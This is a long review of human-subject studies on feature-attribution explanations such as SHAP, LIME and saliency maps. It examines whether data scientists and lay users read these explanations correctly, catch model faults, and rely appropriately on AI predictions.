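- Two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, in which users can change a person's features and watch the prediction respond.

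The interactive tools were the intended remedy. The researchers expected people to think harder when they could explore.

Every participant answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they would remove from the model, why it had misclassified someone, and what change would turn a prediction of low income into one of high income. Two of the five options for each question were correct, and one of those was also easy to reach by common sense. Of the three wrong options, one looked right on the chart, one fitted a common belief about income, and one did neither.

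In one question, participants had to work out the prediction from a person's local chart. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. Two incorrect options gave a low income, each for a different reason. The reason that looked right on the chart was the strongly negative intercept (the GAM's counterpart of the base value), and the one that appealed to common belief was that the person had never married.

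| | No ready-made charts | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints opened (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |

People without ready-made charts took four to six times as long and got about one more question right out of five. The groups with charts or interactive tools scored barely above the 40% expected from guessing, since two of the five options were correct.

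Participants needed more effort and more hints with the two interactive tools than with the fixed charts, and their accuracy was just as low. One participant described the What-If Tool, with its many colours, words and switches, as "extremely burdensome to navigate". Kaur, Conrad and colleagues conclude that people settled for quick answers in both cases, because the fixed charts made everything seem obvious and the interactive tools wore them out.

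The evidence that participants were satisficing rather than guessing is weaker than the headline suggests. The researchers point out that people with explanations mostly chose "plausible" answers, but three of the five options counted as plausible. Random guessing would therefore produce plausible answers 60% of the time, and the four groups chose them between 55% and 65% of the time. Only the GAM group clearly departed from guessing, picking the option with nothing to recommend it 10% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Participants spent four minutes on five questions, which suggests little effort whether they were satisficing or guessing.

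The group without ready-made charts also had access to some attributions through its hints, which included code for ranking the features, a link to a package that explains single predictions and, for the question about the prediction, the local chart itself. On average these participants opened three of the five hints. They were much more likely than the other groups to read documentation and write code. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that people learn more when they have to work for an explanation than to the idea that attributions do harm. The hints alone can't explain the result, since users of the interactive tools opened just as many and gained nothing.

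Across all five groups in the experiment, people who were more confident in their answers were slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), whereas in the 2020 survey confidence and accuracy rose together. The survey asked people to read values off a chart, while the experiment asked them to draw conclusions about a model. The groups without ready-made charts were also less confident and more accurate than the others, which alone could produce a negative correlation in the pooled results.

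### Whether experience helps

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Measures of experience and familiarity together accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores. Experienced people were also less confident that the model was reasonable and more reluctant to deploy it. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that skill makes people more cautious, which is reassuring.

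The later studies found little or no benefit from experience. In the 2024 experiment, experience did not predict how far people settled for good-enough answers, and it made them only slightly less likely to choose the wrong option that looked right on the chart. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists, and the novices did better.

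Each participant spent about an hour with a researcher, exploring a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. They thought aloud while using SHAP charts and a tutorial, and could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions on reading the charts and reasoning about the model. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

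Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to working style. Novices spent 12.1% of the session on the tutorial, compared with 8.7% for experts. Novices also asked what each colour and axis meant, and went back to the charts before answering. Experts began with the data and their own hypotheses, studied one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. One expert, unsure what a score of −0.86 meant, sensibly wondered whether it was a slope and decided not to rely on it.

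Scepticism also led to mistakes. Several experts noticed signs that the model had overfitted to unusual cases, and counted this against SHAP. Only two recognised that the fault was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. The others' mistake was the opposite of the one made by the practitioners who explained away the spike at 38, but it is just as likely to leave a fault uncorrected.

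The difference in scores, two thirds of one question, is too small to show that novices read SHAP better. Given the spread of scores in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices'. The expert and novice labels are also questionable. Naqvi and colleagues set the boundary at 67% on a test of AI knowledge but made adjustments after interviews, so seven of the 11 novices had scored above the boundary and one expert below it. All the participants were between 21 and 30 years old, and the experts averaged less than two years of job experience.

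That narrow range may be the simplest reason experience mattered in the 2020 survey but not here. The survey's 197 respondents varied in how long they had worked in machine learning, so a real effect could show up. The same effect could easily be missed among 23 young people, most of them with graduate degrees. The setting matters too, because survey respondents worked alone and could ignore the tutorial, which gave an advantage to those who already knew such charts. With a researcher watching, novices read the tutorial and caught up.

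The questions also suited the novices, since most required reading SHAP's output carefully and few required doubting it. In the 2024 experiment, people with explanations scored so close to chance that there was little for experience to predict. None of this contradicts the 2020 result, but it suggests that a tutorial and an hour of attention can largely replace what experience adds to chart reading. The studies that planted faults and counted who found them had 10 or 11 participants each, too few to show whether experience helps people find faults.

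### Faults that nobody suspects

In all of these studies, researchers asked participants a question that directed them to the faulty feature. A participant who is asked about age and income will look at the plot for age. Data scientists at work are not asked such questions, and the fault may be one they have never thought of.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined this problem with images. They trained models on data to which they had added a *spurious signal*, an image feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. In one case, the models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and every X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital's tag. Other signals were a pair of stripes and a blurred background. The researchers compared these faulty models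 with sound ones using four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

When the researchers already knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the faulty model's maps did highlight it. They measured this with an image similarity index on which unrelated pictures score well below 0.1, and the maps for the hand X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps of a sound model that did not rely on the tag also highlighted it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model, but it does not prove that the model is faulty.

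The maps were of little use to people without prior knowledge. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only images without it, and a map can't highlight something that isn't in the picture. The blurred background was hard to detect even for people who knew about it, because blur is a property of a whole region and can't be identified from any single spot on the map.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some learned in advance that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested two explanations that are not attributions. TCAV scores how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, and influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation.

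| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV's advantage is that someone who suspects a problem can name it and get a score for it. People with SmoothGrad moved from "probably" to undecided, whether or not they had a warning. Among those without a warning, the difference from the group with no explanation was statistically significant, so the maps raised some doubt. That is a little better than the paper's title implies, but a reviewer who is undecided won't stop a bad model. A one-point difference in medians is also a coarse measure, since warned people with no explanation preferred the faulty model to the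 sound one by the same margin.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal spurious signals that nobody suspects. It proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation can do this. Such a score can establish that the information is present in the explanations, but the studies with the census data suggest that people may still not question what they see. The spike at 38 was clearly visible, and most practitioners in the original inquiry accepted it.

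LIME exposed an unsuspected fault in the newsgroup classifier, but the conditions were favourable. The header words appeared in ordinary examples, they were separate features with names, and they were obviously irrelevant to religion. A tag that appears on one class of X-rays is also a separate, nameable feature and obviously irrelevant, but it may not appear in ordinary examples.

### How companies check models

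In practice, data scientists rarely inspect a model alone. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. They sort the people who work with a model into three roles. *Builders* develop and test it. *Breakers* know the subject, the product or the law, and look for ways the model fails. *Consumers*, such as doctors and loan officers, use its predictions. One person may have more than one role.

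Builders commonly rank the features by importance and share the ranking with breakers, who judge whether it makes sense. One consultant said that the top features were usually banal, and that the fifth or sixth was the first to show something new that a business could act on. Most user studies test a different way of reading the chart, with questions about the largest scores.

Many interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP on single predictions, often when a model behaved unexpectedly, and were generally uneasy about both. One found LIME "highly volatile" because its results varied greatly with the random seed. The same person found SHAP consistent but did not call it good enough. Builders also relied on methods that don't use attributions. They wrote test cases for which they knew how the model should behave, searched for unusual cases, and compared each new model with earlier versions.

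Some faults lie outside the model. One data scientist said that when a model went into a larger system, a colleague advised reusing the previous settings. Something then went wrong, and the hard part was finding out whether the model or the surrounding software had caused it. An attribution explains only how the model responded to the inputs it received, so it would be little help if the software had passed the model the wrong inputs.

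Breakers could supply the domain knowledge that participants in the experiments lacked. A payroll specialist might know at once that "Federal Worker" and "Federal Employee" are the same category, and a radiologist would recognise a hospital's tag. Four of the ten data scientists in Baghele's study said they would want to consult such people before trusting an explanation. But the interviews record what practitioners say they do and did not measure whether breakers catch more faults. Hong and colleagues also recruited people through acquaintances who already cared about the subject. An expert can also invent a more convincing explanation for a strange result than the respondent with the theory about widows, who had no special knowledge.

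## Confidence in understanding and reliance on predictions

Many people see attributions while making a decision, such as whether to lend someone money, rather than while looking for faults in a model. The attributions come with a prediction, which people would ideally follow only when it is right. Those who feel they understand the model may be better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, or may just be more willing to follow the model.

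People's sense that they understood was a poor guide to how well they did in two studies. In Baer and colleagues' curve study, self-ratings were only weakly related to success. In the 2024 census experiment, the more confident data scientists were slightly less accurate. Neither study showed what happens to people's confidence when they have to use what they think they know.

### Ratings before and after a test

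People have an *illusion of explanatory depth* when they believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their knowledge of devices and natural phenomena lower after trying to explain them. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who use SHAP scores.

Participants played private lenders on a lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The estimates came from a random forest with seven features. SHAP scores determined the colour of each cell, with red for features that raised the estimate and blue for those that lowered it. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's estimated risk by 7 percentage points, counted from a base value of 32%. Participants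 could also load other requests, or make up an applicant and see the prediction.

Forty people took part by video call with a researcher, and 107 worked alone online. They repeatedly rated their understanding of the model as a whole from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant that they could name the features, 4 that they understood the features' relative importance, and 7 that they also understood the effects of individual values and how features interact.

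| Average rating | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without scores | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the supervised group, 63% of participants gave a lower rating after seeing their test results than after exploring the scores, as did 72% of the online group. Six of the test's eight questions asked for an applicant's predicted risk, to within a band of 20 percentage points, and the other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The supervised group answered 2.85 questions correctly on average and the online group 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for guessing.

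Writing an explanation lowered the supervised group's confidence in their understanding, as it had in the original research, but hardly affected the online group, who spent less time on it. Taking the test did not lower average confidence in either group. People could get most of the questions wrong and not realize it until they saw their results.

It is less clear how much of this illusion comes from SHAP. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any scores, and exploring the scores added only 0.42, some of which may be due to the extra time. No group went through all the stages without SHAP. The test also required more than many people had claimed to understand. Someone who chose level 4 claimed to know which features matter most, which can be true even if they can't place an applicant's risk in the right band. The study is good evidence that people overrate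 what they learn from local explanations, but weaker evidence that attributions cause this.

Comments from six supervised participants who thought aloud suggest how this happens. They noticed an unusual cell, changed one feature at a time to investigate it, and remembered the result as a rule. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, which left out the effect of another feature. Chromik and colleagues say that participants understood individual predictions but struggled to judge how typical those predictions were.

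### Preferences that reverse with the task

If ratings are unreliable, researchers might use forward simulation instead. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether either measure predicts how well people make decisions with an AI's help. The explanations they used were not attributions, but much of the evidence on attributions relies on the same two measures.

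A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and was correct for 75% of the plates. Its explanations were either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the other, 65 people made their own decisions after seeing its recommendation and explanation.

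The people who predicted the AI's output trusted it more with the pictures, and 62% preferred them. Among those who made real decisions, trust was higher with the lists, which 63% preferred. Yet when the AI was wrong, the decision makers were right 63% of the time with pictures and only 48% with lists. Forward simulation did not reveal this difference, since accuracy was 64% with both. A second run of both experiments gave the same main results.

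Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. Predicting an AI from its explanation requires studying the explanation, but people making a decision can skip it and take the recommendation. Participants in the prediction task had found the lists more demanding, so the decision makers may have given up on them and followed the AI. When 11 other people made the decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the pictures, as participants in the prediction task had. Talking probably made them pay more attention than they otherwise would have, which is a reason for caution with every think-aloud study of attributions.

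Explanations raised accuracy in the real task from 68% with a recommendation alone to 74%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

A study with highlighted text found a similar gap between confidence and performance. According to AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), researchers asked stand-ins for conference organisers to match papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped. They were more confident but made significantly worse decisions.

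### Apartment prices with the weights on show

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the expectation that a model is easier to correct when its workings are fully visible. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The display showed a linear model's actual weights rather than scores computed afterwards by a method such as SHAP, so the explanation was faithful to the model.

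Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of them or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-feature model was

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The researchers chose apartments for which the two models predicted nearly the same prices, so the groups received nearly the same predictions even though they saw different things about the model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price.

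The last two apartments showed the model's weakness, which is that it adds the same amount for every bathroom. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million, $541,000 too high. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,516,000.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. They also reported more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-feature model did in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed it no more closely on the ten ordinary apartments, where everyone would have done better on average by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

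On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed slightly closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The statistics in the paper's appendix imply an average difference of about $37,000, or roughly 2% of the model's price. Showing the weights made people worse at correcting the model by about 0.2 standard deviations, while the group with two visible weights was better at predicting it by about 0.9. On the real apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model.

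The other three experiments looked for the reason:

- The second, with 750 new people, divided the prices by ten to match typical American homes. The results were much the same.
- The third asked 1,000 people to price every apartment before they met the model. Visible weights no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes.
- In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less. With it, the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant.

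Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. Those who had already priced it, or had read a warning, knew it was odd before they looked at the weights. Anchoring may have contributed in the first two experiments, because people who could work out the model's high price had just written it down. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, since the fourth experiment dropped that step and the effect remained. Information overload also fits the results for the model with eight visible weights, since people who saw that model in the first two experiments were the worst at predicting its output and at estimating apartment prices.

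The third experiment also measured reliance more directly, by how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $1 million after the model predicts $1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the simplest visible model and the hidden eight-feature one, so understanding a model better did not make people rely on it more.

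An attribution might distract people in the same way. It could also draw attention to the fault, because a three-bathroom apartment would get a very long bar for bathrooms. The experiments can't show which would happen, and they tested lay people on only one kind of decision.

### Highlights beside a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested actual feature attributions, shown as LIME highlights. Online workers judged whether 50 reviews were positive or negative, with advice from a language model that was right on 42 of them. There were two sets of reviews, one of beers and one of books, with about 100 people in each condition for each set.

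The design corrects a weakness of earlier research. Many studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's advice and explanations 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing. Here the AI was about as accurate as the people, so blind agreement would barely improve their accuracy.

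On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence (its estimate of the chance that it was right), they were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 88%, not a significant difference. Highlights didn't significantly help on the book reviews either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of 1 point on those would cancel a loss of about 5 points on the other eight. The highlights marked only the words that supported the AI's answer, so a reader could stop at a positive opening sentence and miss the complaint at the end.

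For book reviews, the result was the opposite. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* suggests that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, which taught people to be wary. The choice of reviews may also have strongly affected this result, since each set included only eight mistakes.

People's opinions of the highlights were again a poor guide to whether the highlights improved accuracy. When one of the researchers replaced LIME's highlights with hand-picked convincing phrases, the share of people who found the explanations useful rose from 38% to 53% for beer reviews and from 40% to 50% for book reviews, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

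Research on images also finds that people tend to agree with the AI. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, which covers 68 studies of saliency maps, reports that maps led people to infer that the AI was correct and to accept its predictions even when these were wrong or uncertain. Maps improved performance in some studies, but more often they made no difference, and it was not uncommon for them to make it worse. In a study of online comment moderation, *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick gave people advice from an unreliable model about which posts others would consider toxic. Attributions did not help people catch the model's errors.

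### Decisions in familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Attributions seem to help people more if they know something about the subject. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four kinds of explanation with no explanation. Two were attributions, which the paper calls feature importance and feature contribution. The other two were similar past cases and counterfactuals, which show how a case would have to change to get a different prediction.

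Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand a model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. In their study, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants had said they knew more about the first topic than the second. For each of 32 cases, people made a prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and then made a final prediction.

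On the forest task, many of the explanations provided none of the three. On the reoffending task, feature contributions provided more of them than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model appropriately. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a later report of three experiments, found the same advantage for feature contributions even with a complex model.

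The result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument that an attribution can help people judge an answer only if they already have relevant knowledge. But the two tasks differ in more than familiarity, and people can feel knowledgeable about crime without being good at predicting it, for example because they believe a false stereotype about reoffending.

Results may also depend on whether people make their own decision before they see the AI's suggestion. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies differ on this, and that they also measure trust in different ways. The review-reading study showed the suggestion immediately, while the reoffending study asked for the person's own decision first. In the apartment experiments, asking for a decision first was enough to remove the harm from visible weights, so this difference could explain some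 of the disagreement between studies that seem to test the same explanation.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, rather than over-relying because of a fixed human weakness. It acknowledges that explanations did not reduce over-reliance compared with predictions alone in earlier research, but reports experiments in which they did.

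On this account, people check an answer when checking is worth the trouble. In the beer review task, each right answer earned 5 cents, so copying the AI on all 50 reviews earned $2.10 and getting every one right would have earned $2.50. Reading the reviews took about 17 seconds each, or 14 minutes in total, for at most 40 cents more. The researchers had foreseen this and added a bonus of up to a dollar for people who were more than 95% accurate, but few workplaces pay extra for catching an AI's mistakes.

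An explanation can affect whether people check a prediction by making it easier to check. This may be why the pictures of food worked better than the lists. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could see the error by glancing at its pictures of fries. The chest X-ray cards in Han and colleagues' study, which gave clinicians guidance on where to look and what to look for, may have worked in a similar way.

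Attributions often can't make a prediction easier to check, because they describe only the model. A lender who sees that an applicant's dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 points can't tell from this whether the applicant will pay. Highlights in a text or an image are more promising, since the reader can inspect the marked part directly. But among people who said they used the explanations for reviews, about three in ten used them to read faster, and only 17% used them to check the AI's decision. Reading only the marked words is a quick check, but it misses any evidence against the AI's decision in the unmarked words.

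## Changing the presentation to improve understanding

Changing what readers see might fix some of these failures, and a few changes have already worked. Showing scores as bars removed the effect of word length, and signed scores made a model much easier to predict while they were on the screen. Interactive tools meant to make data scientists think harder did not help. Other remedies add words, context, familiar features or a chatbot. Readers usually like these additions, but many of the studies didn't test whether readers understood more.

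### Counting towards the outcome people want

Readers of signed scores have to keep track of which outcome a positive score supports. If a model rejects a loan application and the chart shows contributions towards rejection, high debts get a positive score and a steady job gets a negative one, so positive scores count against the applicant.

In *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) tested two ways to make the direction of a feature's contribution clearer. *Positive framing* always shows contributions as for or against the outcome the user wants, here approval, even if the model rejects the application. *Semantic labels* put the direction into words, such as "this feature leads to +5% eligibility".

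Participants who judged explanations of loan decisions and music recommendations found positive framing more understandable, even when the prediction was negative. When labels were added, framing no longer made a difference, but positive labels did better than negative ones.

Both changes are easy to make, but the study only measured how understandable the explanations seemed, and a label could encourage other misreadings. "+5%" suggests a fixed change in percentage points, but a score in log-odds doesn't correspond to one. Even if the scores are in units of probability, "leads to" may suggest that increasing the feature would add another 5 points.

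### Context and exploration for an insurance quote

Lay readers often don't know why a model would use a feature at all. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, tried to supply the missing knowledge. Their 80 participants, who knew little about AI or insurance, advised a fictional customer called Marianne about the price of her car insurance. Everyone saw a card for each feature, with its SHAP score as an amount added to or taken off the price. Some also got one or both of two additions:

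- *Context* included an introduction to how the model sets prices and how to read the cards. Each card had a note from an insurance expert on why the feature matters, and an extra card explained that the model does not use gender.
- *Exploration* let people re-sort the cards and see the price for other values of a feature. In one example, a quote of €187.22 would fall to €143.91 if the car were a Citroën Saxo.

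Participants could use the display while they judged 22 statements as true or false, or answered "I don't know". The statements were about which features affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether the effects would be the same for someone else.

| Display | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.4 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.9 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.3 | 4.27 |
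| With both | 15.1 | 4.79 |

Adding context raised the score by 1.15 answers on average, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 2.4 answers. Adding exploration made no significant difference to the score. Both additions significantly raised satisfaction, so a designer who went by satisfaction alone would have kept exploration without evidence that it improved understanding.

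The test may have favored context over exploration. For instance, the card about gender would directly answer a question about whether gender affects the price. Exploration shows what would happen if a feature changed, which SHAP scores can't show, but none of the three kinds of statement covered that. Bove and colleagues note that Cheng and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with interaction improving understanding but not satisfaction. They suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any explanation pleases them.

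### Sentences in place of colours

Readers of a heatmap have to judge shades and piece together scattered words. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) turned the attribution scores into sentences. They used integrated gradients to explain how BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative and sorted news articles into four topics.

In one version, software inserted high-scoring words and phrases into sentence templates, so the resulting sentences could not be wrong about which words scored highly. GPT-3.5 wrote the other version after receiving each text with the scores in brackets, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)". It could add associations and summaries that a template can't.

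Ten people with a background in computational linguistics predicted BERT's answers from the text and one type of explanation. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how easy it was to understand.

| | Heatmap | Templates | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews:** correct predictions | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Correct when BERT was wrong | 74.5% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
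| **News articles:** correct predictions | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Correct when BERT was wrong | 70.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

People found GPT-3.5's sentences easiest on both tasks, but on news articles they predicted BERT's output slightly less well with those sentences than with a heatmap. The templates were no better than heatmaps for prediction, and people found the templates easier than heatmaps only on film reviews.

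GPT-3.5 also made mistakes with the scores. It described some low-scoring words as important and tended to leave out high-scoring words that seem uninformative, such as function words. On film reviews, it interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of its explanations. A negative score meant that a word counted against BERT's answer, but GPT-3.5 often treated it as a sign of negative sentiment. One explanation changed "good premise" to "bad premise".

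The better predictions on film reviews may be partly due to leakage. GPT-3.5 had access to BERT's answer when it generated the explanations. Feldhus and colleagues removed the label and similar words from them, but a remark that the reviewer "enjoyed" parts of the film still gives a strong hint. GPT-3.5's explanations also cast doubt on 55% of BERT's wrong answers on film reviews, without instructions to do so. With only two possible answers, a reader who learns that BERT seems to be wrong can work out what it answered. This hint is much less useful with four news topics, which fits the results.

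### Language models that narrate SHAP charts

Newer systems give a language model more background so that it can write for a particular reader. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a package that sends GPT the SHAP scores and chart, along with plain names for the features, their meanings, the purpose of the model being explained and the reader's level of expertise. The package also includes instructions to prevent known errors. In early trials, for example, GPT confused the base value with the prediction for the person.

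One study tested contextual text alongside SHAP charts for a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors rated five statements about how well they understood the explanations, from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average was 1.55 for the SHAP charts alone, 2.64 with ordinary GPT text and 3.28 with the contextual text. The doctors' ratings rose from 3.25 for the charts alone to 3.9 with ordinary text and 4.2 with contextual text, and they preferred short texts. The study had seven participants and did not test their understanding, so it shows only that the text is worth studying further.

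The package's sample text also shows a risk of using a language model to explain the scores. For a patient whose level of one liver enzyme had a score of −0.03, GPT wrote that the level "might be in a safer range". That is a sensible medical guess, but SHAP provides no reason for the score. Readers of a bare chart often invent such reasons themselves. When a language model supplies them in fluent prose beside real numbers, readers may not notice which parts come from the model being explained.

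Ratings of the text can't reveal this problem. In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), language models graded 660 explanations that other language models had written with or without SHAP or LIME scores. Supplying the scores improved only one of the ratings and accounted for about 2% of its variation, while the choice of language model accounted for up to 50% of the variation in a rating. An explanation can therefore be rated highly even if the model that wrote it was given no attributions.

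People may also simply like text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants reported better comprehension and more trust with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 kept its advantage only when it was shown as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people were responding to the format.

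XAIstories, a system by Martens and colleagues that turns SHAP scores into short narratives, provides the most promising evidence that narration improves demonstrated understanding. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw these narratives instead of raw SHAP output tended to do much better on an objective measure of understanding. General users found the narratives more convincing than the SHAP explanations alone in 93% of cases. The narratives did not change how often people's own decisions agreed with the AI's.

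In a comparison summarized in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 56 participants rated a language model's explanations as clearer and easier to use than LIME's, but the comparison did not report higher perceived understanding.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested narrated SHAP scores on five tasks and found no gain in accuracy on any of them. The scores explained a model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also stood in for the human readers. These simulated readers reported more confidence with explanations, and a comparison with placebo text suggested that having any text at all caused this. When the inputs were unlike anything in the training data, the narratives seemed to make the readers worse at flagging unreliable forecasts.

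These results are a reason for caution, but they provide little evidence about people. In the first task, readers judged how far each forecast was from the true value, choosing from four bands. They were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP scores and the model's accuracy statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the narrative. Always choosing the most common band would have been right 48% of the time. SHAP scores don't show how wrong a forecast is, so even a narrative that described them perfectly might not have helped.

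### Choosing features that people know

Even a clearly worded explanation is little use to readers who don't know the features it mentions, such as "serum creatinine". Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) addressed this before training the model in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They used their Feature Understandability Scale, on which people rate how well they understand each feature. About 30 people rated each feature in two datasets, one for predicting which customers would leave a telephone company and one for predicting who smokes.

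For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the five most informative features and a second on the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. The second smoking model used height, age, gender, haemoglobin and weight. The first used serum creatinine and a liver enzyme instead of age and weight.

Software turned the SHAP scores into sentences. In one example, a customer was likely to leave "because their Contract is Month-to-month", among other reasons, but below-average total charges counted against the prediction.

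When 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, explanations with familiar features scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, but neither difference was significant. Another 60 people saw explanations from both models side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one with familiar features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data, both significantly more than half.

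Rossberg and colleagues reasonably consider the side-by-side test more sensitive, but a forced choice doesn't measure how much people prefer one explanation over the other. Two thirds of people might choose the explanation with familiar words even if it were only slightly clearer. The researchers acknowledge that neither test checked what people had learned about the model.

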